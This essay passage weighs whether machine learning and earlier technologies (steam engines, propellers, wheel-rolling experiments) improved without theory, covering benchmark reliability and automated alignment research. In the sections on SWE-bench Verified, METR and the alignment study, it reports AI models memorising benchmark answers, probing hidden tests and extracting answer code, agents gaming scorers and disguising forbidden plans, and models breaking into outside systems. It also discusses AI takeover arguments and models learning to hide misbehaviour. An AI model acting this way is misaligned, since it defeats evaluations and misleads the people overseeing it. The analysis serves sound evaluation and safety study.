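Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for all their models and read off some losses partway through, while the learning rate was still high. Shorter runs with their own schedules would have reached lower losses, so the method made training on less data look worse than it was. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both results and found that the schedule wasn't essential. They traced the disagreement to a compute count that left out the last layer, a warm-up that was too long for small models, and optimizer settings that weren't tuned for each model size. The Hoffmann team's correction therefore held up better than their explanation of the disagreement. Developers who followed Kaplan's curve had no theory that could have shown them its slope was wrong.

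The exponents are still unexplained. One proposal tries to explain them using the geometry of the data. Suppose the examples vary in d independent directions, and the model divides this space into N cells with one answer for each. The cells are about N^(−1/d) wide. For example, a hundred cells are each 1/100 wide on a line but 1/10 wide in a square. If the error depends on the width of the cells, the exponent is proportional to 1/d. But predicting the exponent for a language model would require knowing d for ordinary text, which nobody can work out from a description of the text.

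Other proposals derive the exponents from how a network packs many features into a limited number of units, or from power laws in the tasks themselves. LSTMs and transformers have different exponents, which suggests that the network's design may matter too. Simon and colleagues conclude that no framework reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings, although recent work has begun to make progress.

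### The case for a theory

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon's team concede that theory plays little part in the field's daily practice, where most methods still come from trial and error. But they expect a theory they call learning mechanics, which would predict overall quantities such as the loss without following every weight. They offer five kinds of evidence that it is emerging:

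- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. A deep linear network, like the one in Rahimi's speech, learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later.
- Networks often become easier to describe as their size approaches infinity, just as the gas laws follow from assuming a huge number of particles. μP came out of this kind of analysis.
- Some measurements follow simple laws. The scaling laws are one example.
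- Theorists can separate the effects of different hyperparameters. In ordinary gradient descent on batches, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps often leaves the course of training nearly unchanged.
- Different networks behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical images when they start from the same random noise.

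One of the measured laws concerns the toy bowl's limit on the learning rate, 2/h, where h is the curvature. When researchers train a real network on all its data at once with learning rate η, the steepest curvature of the loss typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Curvature above 2/η would make training diverge in the toy bowl, but in a real network the resulting oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. Theorists can now predict this behaviour closely, but they cannot yet explain why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

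Others doubt that a general theory is possible. In the 2023 interviews, Alex Smola called understanding such flexible functions in general "mission impossible". Preetum Nakkiran pointed out that nobody has defined what the theory should be about. If a "deep network" can have any architecture, the theory has to cover every possible learning program, but if the definition is a list of current designs, the theory may not apply to the next one. The similarities between different networks give some hope of solving this problem, but Simon's team acknowledge that the apparent similarity of internal representations depends heavily on how it is measured.

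Zachary Lipton, who had criticized the field's scholarship with Steinhardt, said that theory had not even caught up with the deep learning of 2014. Since then, practitioners had moved on to models trained on a combination of web data, specialised data and human feedback. He also questioned whether older methods such as linear models and kernel machines were well understood. They relied on features that people designed by hand, and he said nobody had a satisfying theory of what made a feature good. If so, the theories of the old NIPS left out much of what made its methods work.

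Lipton's complaint that theory gives no reliable guidance seems right for choosing data or inventing layers, but too strong for setting the learning rate. Andrew Gordon Wilson rejected the claim that there had been no progress, arguing that many supposed mysteries, such as the success of models with more parameters than data points, also occur in simple linear models. Nakkiran agreed that there had been progress, despite his doubts about definitions. He said in Goldblum and colleagues that without any understanding, nobody would have any idea how a model would behave with one more parameter.

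Simon's team also address why anyone should build a theory if AI will understand itself first. They say that theory is already useful, and that breakthroughs will more likely come from human experts working with AI than from AI alone. They add that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory that humans can follow. They give no evidence for the forecast about collaboration, but the point about oversight doesn't depend on it. Their reply also doesn't imply that automated researchers need a theory to improve AI. AI systems that help to build a theory could also use it.

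### What kind of understanding the field has

Researchers' understanding of machine learning spans all four grades. They have a full theory only in some areas, where they can derive suitable starting weights, how the learning rate should change with network width, and the behaviour of some simplified networks. For the loss of large models and the best batch size, they rely mostly on measured laws. They know that gated layers and batch normalization matter, and roughly when, but their explanations are partial or disputed. Many inherited settings, such as the usual values of β₁ and β₂, are still closer to recipes.

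Practice has tended to lead theory in inventing the parts of a network, although an explanation, even a mistaken one, sometimes guided the inventor. Theory has led more often in working out how to scale networks up. Cost is probably part of the reason, since a researcher can try a new layer cheaply in a small model, but nobody can afford to try dozens of learning rates on the largest models. The claim that people improved AI without theory is therefore truer of the small experiments that produced new methods than of the work of scaling those methods up.

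## When can a score stand in for understanding?

Researchers who work by trial and error have to decide which changes to keep. With a score they can trust, they can pick the better of two methods without being able to explain either. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for machine learning researchers' practice of justifying a new method largely by beating the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark. Automated researchers could follow the same rule, provided that the scores remain trustworthy when somebody searches very hard for a higher one.

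### How benchmarks let gains accumulate

Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the whole field depends on "one simple trick". Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, do whatever they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set. The ranking is the same whether a method has a theory behind it or is a hack that someone found by accident.

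In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician David Donoho (2023) credits three practices with turning such rankings into steady progress: shared data, shared code and competition on a public leaderboard. Together they produce the frictionless reproducibility that Recht has praised. A researcher who hears of a new result can rerun it within minutes, change something and see whether the score goes up. Donoho writes that the leaderboard reduces a contribution to essentially one number, which other people can reproduce.

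If fifty groups each find a change that cuts the error by 1%, and the changes combine, the error falls by about 40% (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), even if no group can say why its change works. Real changes often combine less neatly, as the ablations of the transformer showed, but each group can at least check whether its change still helps when added to the others.

Donoho thinks all three practices are necessary. Contestants for Netflix's million-dollar prize for better film recommendations shared a dataset and a leaderboard but generally not their code, so they could not easily build on each other's work. Some of the Pentagon's early contests in speech and face recognition had the same weakness. Without a leaderboard, researchers have no common task to improve on. Donoho admits that he and many other mathematical scientists at first found it hard to accept that a whole field could rest on leaderboards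 and rerunnable code, with so little formal analysis.

He also argues that these practices, more than deep learning itself, produced the recent progress. If deep learning had not taken off in 2012, he thinks, other methods could have improved in much the same way with similar investment. Nobody can test this directly, but the poorer scaling of LSTMs compared with transformers suggests that the choice of method matters too. A community that had kept improving the LSTM might have needed far more computing to make the same progress.

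Donoho also warns that when a contest is very close, random tweaks can win by luck. He relies on other researchers to examine the winning method and find out whether it lasts.

### Luck and reuse

Luck can be larger than many published gains. Suppose a model would classify 80% of all images of some kind correctly. On a test set of 10,000 such images, its score will typically miss 80% by about one standard error:

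$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10{,}000}} = 0.004$$

The standard error is 0.4 percentage points. If a researcher tests 1,000 equally good variants with independent errors, the highest-scoring one will on average land about 3.2 standard errors, or 1.3 points, above its true score.

Variants of the same network usually fail on many of the same images, so an unusually easy test set raises their scores together and hardly affects the comparison. If two models with 80% accuracy make independent errors, only one of them is right on 32% of the images. For two similar variants, that figure may be only 4%. In that case, the best of the 1,000 variants would beat the typical one by a little under half a point by chance.

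A researcher who looks at each score before designing the next variant can make the test score more misleading. Imagine a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions with random answers, so that no method can do better than 50% on new questions. A program submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, and the best set scores about 51.6%. The program then reverses the guesses in every set that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer to each question. Every set now matches the answer key slightly more often than chance, and taking the majority combines these advantages. The combined guesses score about 60% on this test but still 50% on new questions.

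With four times as many submissions, the best single set would rise only to about 51.8%, while the vote would reach about 69%. Researchers can do this without meaning to, because whenever they keep the settings that scored well on a holdout set and build on them, a little information about that set gets into their methods. After years of such tuning by thousands of people, the scores on a popular benchmark could mean very little.

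### The rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this fear on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. Both measure how accurately a model identifies what an image shows. The team built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and labelling instructions. They then ran existing models on the new images. The table shows the accuracy of four of these models.

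| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best network tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance could account for only a point or two of the drop. By another common measure, the best ImageNet model's drop equaled about five years of progress.

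But the models finished in almost the same order as before. If researchers had merely been fitting the old test images, the newer models, with more tuning behind them, should have lost most of their lead on the new ones. Instead their lead grew. On CIFAR-10, the new scores lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7$$

Models that scored 90% and 95% on the old test would score about 79.4% and 87.9% on the new images, so a 5-point lead would grow to 8.5 points. On ImageNet, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

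Recht and his co-authors therefore blame the drop mainly on slightly harder images. For ImageNet, they had asked several paid workers whether each image showed a given object. Models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test set when the new one used images that most workers had picked. Their scores were almost 12 points lower on a set whose images were picked about as often as the original's. Every image in both new sets had a correct label. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued that even this matched set was harder than intended, because pick rates estimated from a few workers are noisy, and that this explained most of the ImageNet drop.

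The test can't exclude every kind of overfitting. If reuse had inflated all the scores by the same amount, their order wouldn't have changed and the test wouldn't have detected it. Recht and colleagues don't know why reuse didn't cause worse overfitting, but they offer two possible reasons. One is that researchers mostly build on a result only when it clearly beats the previous best. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that enforces this by revealing a new score only after a clear improvement. The voting trick would fail on it because the program would learn almost nothing from its random guesses. The other possible reason is that models trained in the usual way are too similar for anyone to pick out one that suits a particular test set. Consistent with this, the networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10.

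Later work by Hardt's group points the same way. Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but with deliberately different classes and rough labels, and found that the main network designs, when trained and tested on it, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports the group's finding that when the people labelling the data are unreliable, a benchmark's builders do best to collect only one label per item. Wrong labels lower every model's score but need not change the ranking much.

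A benchmark can therefore be a good guide to which method is better even if its scores are a poor guide to how well that method will work on new data. Researchers working by trial and error mainly need the ranking, but a hospital that wants to know how often a system will misread a scan needs an accurate error rate.

### Scores that stop measuring the task

The results from the rebuilt test sets are reassuring, but in that case the items were mostly sound and the models had not trained on them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, met neither condition. Its 500 problems come from real fixes to open-source software. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model cannot see.

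In 2024, OpenAI commissioned software engineers to select the problems in SWE-bench Verified in order to exclude faulty ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In about a third of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

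About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A system that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Comparisons between the leading models therefore depended increasingly on problems that an honest solution may not pass.

Models could still pass some of these problems by reproducing memorized answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned an option that the hidden tests required but the description left out. The model had apparently memorized the option from the software's release notes. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had been trained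 on more of the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, and the *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed".

One proposed remedy is to keep adding items that current models get wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress on such dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

A capable system can also target the scorer directly. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon, or the length of task a model completes half the time, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. On one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected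 a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

None of the three rules gives the number that METR wanted. A model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the estimates robust. It relied instead on the general trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not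 far ahead of its rivals.

The engineers and METR's staff could spot these failures because they understood the tasks well enough to tell when a rejected program was correct or a passing one had exploited a loophole. An automated researcher that only maximises the score would treat the loophole as an improvement, so a person or another program has to check the results against what the score was supposed to measure.

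### When there may be no second try

In alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, the most important test may be impossible to run. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares title the chapter on AI companies' alignment efforts "An Alchemy, Not a Science". They accept that companies can build powerful systems without understanding them. According to the summary of the book in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), this alarms them because they expect one of these systems eventually to escape human control and wipe out humanity.

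Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into the periods before and after a system becomes able to defeat humanity. Before that point, developers can test a method, see it fail and try another. After it, a system that tried to kill everyone would succeed, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Developers can test their methods only on weaker systems, but the methods have to work "on the first try" on the stronger one.

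If this is right, good benchmark results would not be enough. Image classifiers scored more than 10 points lower on new images that a careful team collected to match those in ImageNet. Their ranking stayed the same, which was what mattered for choosing a classifier. But a developer who knows that method A makes a system safer than method B still doesn't know whether A makes it safe enough. The developer needs to know how safe the system is in absolute terms, and nobody has yet been able to test that kind of system.

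Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs with AI, reject the sharp line between before and after. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they point out that most technologies develop gradually. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. In their view, AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances, while developers can still observe and correct problems. They add that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and they attribute this to OpenAI releasing models, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, without any grand solution to alignment.

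Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the objection that AI may advance slowly. They answered with a story about enslaved dragons that, however slowly they grew, would roast their owners once mature. Barnett and his co-authors reply that an imaginary animal can't show whether slow growth makes a real technology safer. They also complain that the book makes no predictions testable on present systems, and Albergotti likewise found no way to disprove its argument. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter answered that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so a lack of evidence from today's systems would not rule it out.

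The two sides disagree mainly about whether failures in the middle range will be visible and resemble the later ones. Gradual progress gives developers more chances to learn only if they can see what is going wrong. A recent case gives each side some support. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during badly configured security tests. The company wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits had missed a serious fault, but it came to light, the harm was limited, and Anthropic added tests for it, as Barnett and his co-authors would expect.

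A good result can also be ambiguous. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI could catch worse tendencies too. If later models show much less misbehavior, METR might become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. In that case, repeated correction would have improved the score without fixing the problem. Researchers can't tell from the score alone whether a model misbehaves less or has learned to hide it. They would need some understanding of what happens inside the model.

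### Automated alignment research on measurable failures

Many alignment failures do have usable scores, and automated trial and error has worked well on them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme that covered ten failures, such as deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model by retraining it.

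The agents worked in a small version of Donoho's research community. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and posted the code and score to a shared forum. They continued until progress stopped, for up to 48 hours. When the researchers removed the forum in a run on flattery, the final score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each condition only once, so this is only weak evidence that sharing helps.

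The designers took several precautions against empty gains. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and for each of them the team calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A rise from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the gap closed across the benchmarks, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions, and the team hid a further whole benchmark from them.

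On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the team selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of the automated conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. Using several different measures therefore helped make the score a usable substitute for an explanation.

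The comparison with people is less informative. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and his co-authors acknowledge that choosing the best attempt biases the figure upwards, and they do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

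Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. The agents did draw on earlier research, though. On flattery, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper.

Anthropic's summary also says that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, which is stronger than the evidence allows. The study rejected a method only if its score on general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following fell by more than chance could explain. The instruction-following test had 200 prompts, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the methods had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. Some of the ten share a starting model, so the true odds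 are less extreme, but the methods probably made the models worse at following instructions.

Some agents tried to exploit the scorer. Chen and colleagues had another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 look for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a better score by chance, and one called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the confirmed cases became a reported result. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

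In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is closer to what AI companies would want, but Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on the same audit that was used to measure its success.

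The study does not test the situation that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Its main experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which had no power to resist retraining, and targeted failures that people already knew how to measure. Chen and his co-authors say that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. An agent also has nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They expect some failures to show up only in work that lasts for days, which would make each trial slow and expensive. Feedback on capability is easier to get, so they worry that automated researchers will improve alignment more slowly than capability.

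## Have people improved other technologies without understanding them?

Machine learning is too young to provide evidence on whether trial and error can keep improving a technology for a century or more, but older technologies can provide it. If LeCun was right that the steam engine and the airplane came before the theories that explain them, there is support from outside AI for step 3 of the argument from practice, the claim that improvement does not require understanding.

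### The steam engine

The dates support LeCun. Thomas Newcomen built his first successful steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. James Watt thought of his main improvement, the separate condenser, in 1765 and patented it in 1769. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot published a theory of the most work any engine can get from heat. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson stated the first two laws of thermodynamics around 1850, well over a century after Newcomen's engine.

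But part of the relevant science was older than the engine. Experiments in the 1640s and 1650s had shown that the atmosphere exerts pressure, and Newcomen's engine ran on this pressure. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a spray of cold water condensed the steam, and the air above pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. A piston half a metre across has an area of about 0.2 square metres. Atmospheric pressure is about 100,000 newtons per square metre, so the force on the piston can't exceed about 20,000 newtons, the weight of two tonnes. Anyone who knew the air pressure could have worked out this limit before building the engine.

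Watt knew more. In the winter of 1763–64, while repairing a model Newcomen engine at the University of Glasgow, he found that each stroke used several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold. The cold spray that condensed the steam also cooled the cylinder, and much of the steam for the next stroke then condensed on the metal and did no work. He also found that steam could bring about six times its own weight of cold water to the boil. This surprised him until the chemist Joseph Black told him about latent heat, the heat that water absorbs when it turns to steam and releases when it condenses. Modern figures agree with Watt's. Condensing a kilogram of steam releases about 2,260 kilojoules, about six times the 377 kilojoules needed to heat a kilogram of water from 10°C to 100°C.

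Watt solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel that stayed cold, so the cylinder could stay hot. This cut coal use by more than half. Watt later denied that he owed the idea to Black's theory, but he had learned from his own measurements where the heat was going. He knew which part of the engine mattered and by how much, although he had no theory that let him derive an engine's performance.

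Carnot's theory supplied what Watt lacked. In modern form, it states that the share of heat an engine can turn into work is at most

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Steam at 100°C (373 kelvins) and a condenser at 30°C (303 kelvins) give a limit of 19%. Raising the steam to 180°C lifts the limit to 33%. Engineers such as Richard Trevithick were already using hotter, high-pressure steam by then, but the formula explains why it helped and how much room was left for improvement.

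Cornwall's mines are a better example for LeCun than Watt is. From 1811, the monthly *Lean's Engine Reporter* listed how much water the mines' pumping engines raised for each bushel of coal, so engineers could see which designs did best and copy them. By the 1840s the engines' average performance had more than tripled, although hardly any of these engineers can have read Carnot. The *Reporter* served much the same purpose as the public leaderboards that Donoho credits for progress in machine learning.

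### Propellers and small models

The airplane is a weaker example on LeCun's list if it is meant to show people succeeding without research. *Building a Research Establishment*, a chapter in a history of American aerodynamics, describes the Wright brothers' work as a programme of engineering research that combined careful laboratory experiments with flight tests. It rejects the common picture of them as two ingenious tinkerers. But the Wrights succeeded without a complete theory of flight, and so did later propeller designers. Watts (1920) warned readers of his book on propeller design that they would be disappointed if they hoped for a strictly logical and mathematical theory.

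William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University began testing propellers during the First World War for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which later became NASA. Stanford Libraries' *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* lists a 1979 case study of their work by the engineer Walter Vincenti, who called their method parameter variation. Engineers using this method systematically change a device's features and measure its performance each time, which gives them the data they need for design when no adequate theory can supply it.

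In their first series of tests, Durand and Lesley put 48 model propellers in a wind tunnel. They chose three values for the pitch (how far the propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through the air like a screw through wood). They chose two values each for blade width, blade outline, cross-section and the way the pitch changed along the blade. They tested every combination (3 × 2⁴ = 48), which machine learning researchers would call a grid search.

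To apply the results to full-size propellers, the engineers needed a rule for changing scale. Two propellers of the same shape should behave alike if they have the same ratio of flying speed V to rotation speed n times diameter D. Their thrust is then

$$T = C\,\rho\,n^2 D^4, \qquad \text{with } C \text{ fixed by the shape and by } \frac{V}{nD}$$

where ρ is the density of the air. Suppose a propeller 2.7 metres across turns 25 times a second on an airplane flying at 45 metres a second, so that V/(nD) is 0.67. A model 0.9 metres across, in a wind of 18 metres a second, has the same ratio if it turns 30 times a second. The full-size propeller then produces (25/30)² × 3⁴ ≈ 56 times the model's thrust.

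This rule can be derived from physics without solving the equations for the flow around the blades. But it is approximate, because it leaves out the air's viscosity and compressibility. Durand and Lesley therefore also measured five full-size propellers in flight and compared them with models of similar shape in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (1926).

Durand and Lesley's method closely resembles the sweeps that researchers run on small neural networks. Both need a rule for scaling up the results. The propeller rule is closer to μP, which theorists derived, than to the Step Law, which was fitted to data. Durand and Lesley could also check their rule on several full-size propellers, while developers of the largest language models can hardly ever run such checks at full size.

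Durand and Lesley didn't need a theory of the propeller, but they had to know which features might matter and which ratio to keep fixed. Their data later helped other people look for an explanation. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* compares the speed of the air behind the propeller with the speed of the blade tips, both as multiples of flying speed. Under normal flying conditions, plotting one against the other gave a straight line whose slope depended mainly on the effective width of the blades.

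### Mokyr's thesis

The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives a reason to doubt that progress without explanation lasts. He distinguishes prescriptive knowledge (how to do something) from propositional knowledge (how some part of the world works), and calls the propositional knowledge behind a technique its epistemic base. People can find a technique by luck even if its base is very narrow, but they will then struggle to improve it, adapt it to new conditions or find other uses for it. A broad base lets them keep making improvements for longer.

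People canned food for decades before they understood why it kept. In 1810 the French confectioner Nicolas Appert published a method for preserving food by sealing it in jars and boiling them. The chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac thought it worked because the jars lacked oxygen, and Louis Pasteur's work showed the importance of killing microbes only in the 1860s. Somebody who believed the oxygen explanation had no reason to worry about the temperature in the middle of a large tin. Heat spreads slowly through solid food, and the time it needs grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the middle of a tin twice as large in every direction takes about four times as long to get hot. A canner who copied the boiling time from small tins would sell spoiled food, much as a researcher who copies a learning rate from a small network can ruin a large one.

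Mokyr thinks something like this held back whole economies. He writes in *Long Term Growth and Technological Change* that societies produced many significant inventions before the Industrial Revolution, some of them path-breaking, but that technology contributed little to economic growth. Better markets and institutions mattered more. Growth has since been much faster, averaging around 1.5% a year in Sweden and the United Kingdom over the past 200 years, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025). At that rate, income per person doubles about every 47 years.

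In this account, the change began in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when scientists started to insist on precise measurement, controlled experiments and reproducible results. These habits improved the exchange between the two kinds of knowledge, and the Academy gives the steam engine as a typical example. Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

Some economic historians give craftsmen more of the credit. According to Mokyr's *Bottom-up or top-down*, Maxine Berg and Stephan Epstein see small improvements by mostly unknown craftsmen as the core of technological progress before the Industrial Revolution. Many breakthroughs of the Industrial Revolution also needed no science. Econlib cites the spinning jenny, a machine by the tinkerer James Hargreaves that let one worker spin many threads at once. In an essay quoted by the writer Sam Littlefair, Mokyr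 concedes that few eighteenth-century inventions were purely science-driven.

Other critics point to different causes. Robert Allen argues that British inventors built labour-saving machines because wages were high and coal was cheap. Littlefair objects that the universities and societies that produced the knowledge needed funding, and thinks colonial and military appropriation paid for them. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) calls the winners fully deserving but says the Nobel committee overstated their work, since nobody has fully explained growth driven by innovation.

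The jenny and the craftsmen are evidence against the idea that science started the Industrial Revolution. They are weaker evidence against Mokyr's claim about why progress continued, because a single invention can't show whether more would have followed. But the evidence for his claim is also weak. Earlier societies had smaller markets, fewer literate people and slower communication, any of which could have stalled progress even if craftsmen had understood their techniques perfectly. The Cornish engines kept improving for decades without thermodynamics, although their builders did have Watt's measurements.

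If Mokyr is right, machine learning could still keep improving without a formal theory. What he calls propositional knowledge includes observed regularities as well as formal science, and he treats the difference between them as one of degree. A scaling law or the result of a good ablation would therefore broaden the field's epistemic base. On this reading, automated researchers would risk stalling if they collected recipes without learning anything general from them.

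### The wheel experiments

In an experiment, researchers can hold constant the markets, wages and literacy that complicate the history. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi asked French students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next student in the chain.

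The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Weights close to the hub lower the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. Weights further out at the top and on the downhill side shift the centre of mass, which gives the wheel a better start. Moving any weight outwards also raises the moment of inertia, so the fastest wheels balance the two effects.

On their last attempts, the first students in each chain averaged 123.6 metres an hour and the fifth students averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum. After the attempts, every student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would win. Guessing among the three possible answers would give an average score of 3.3 out of 10. The students averaged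 4.6 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth, so their understanding stayed about the same while the wheels got faster.

In another 14 chains, the students could also write down a theory for the next person, but their wheels improved no faster. Most theories covered only one of the two effects or neither, and just 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got a complete one. Students who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built balanced, compact wheels, then did better on the questions about inertia and worse on those about the centre of mass. The partial theory had narrowed what they tried. The inventors' explanation of batch normalization could have done the same to anyone who believed it.

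The review article *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* takes such results to mean that improvement over generations requires only selective copying of successful solutions. However, the students didn't search blindly. They tended to put the centre of mass either at the hub or towards the top on the downhill side, where it helps. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin objected that imperfect understanding is not the same as none, and that learners "do not tinker at random". Boyd still thought the evidence favoured copying, although he and his colleagues agreed that intelligence plays some part.

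Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, a team in Lyon, thought the test was at fault and repeated the experiment with different questions in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, their account of the project, explains that students in the original test could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference" for each pair, and that "no difference" was always wrong. A student who assumed that the three answers were equally common would choose it about three times in ten, and so could score no more than about seven out of ten. Osiurak's team removed this option, wrote two longer tests of 24 questions each and added a control group that never used the wheel. In their version, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed. They found the same in a 2022 study, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative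 technological culture through convergent transformations*.

A third version suggests that the result depends heavily on how understanding is measured. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 90 people in 18 chains in Gothenburg, also without the "no difference" option. Scores on the wheel pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to how fast a person's wheels were. The team also graded each written theory from 0 to 4 for how well it covered the two effects. These grades rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test measured the wrong skill, because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing other people's.

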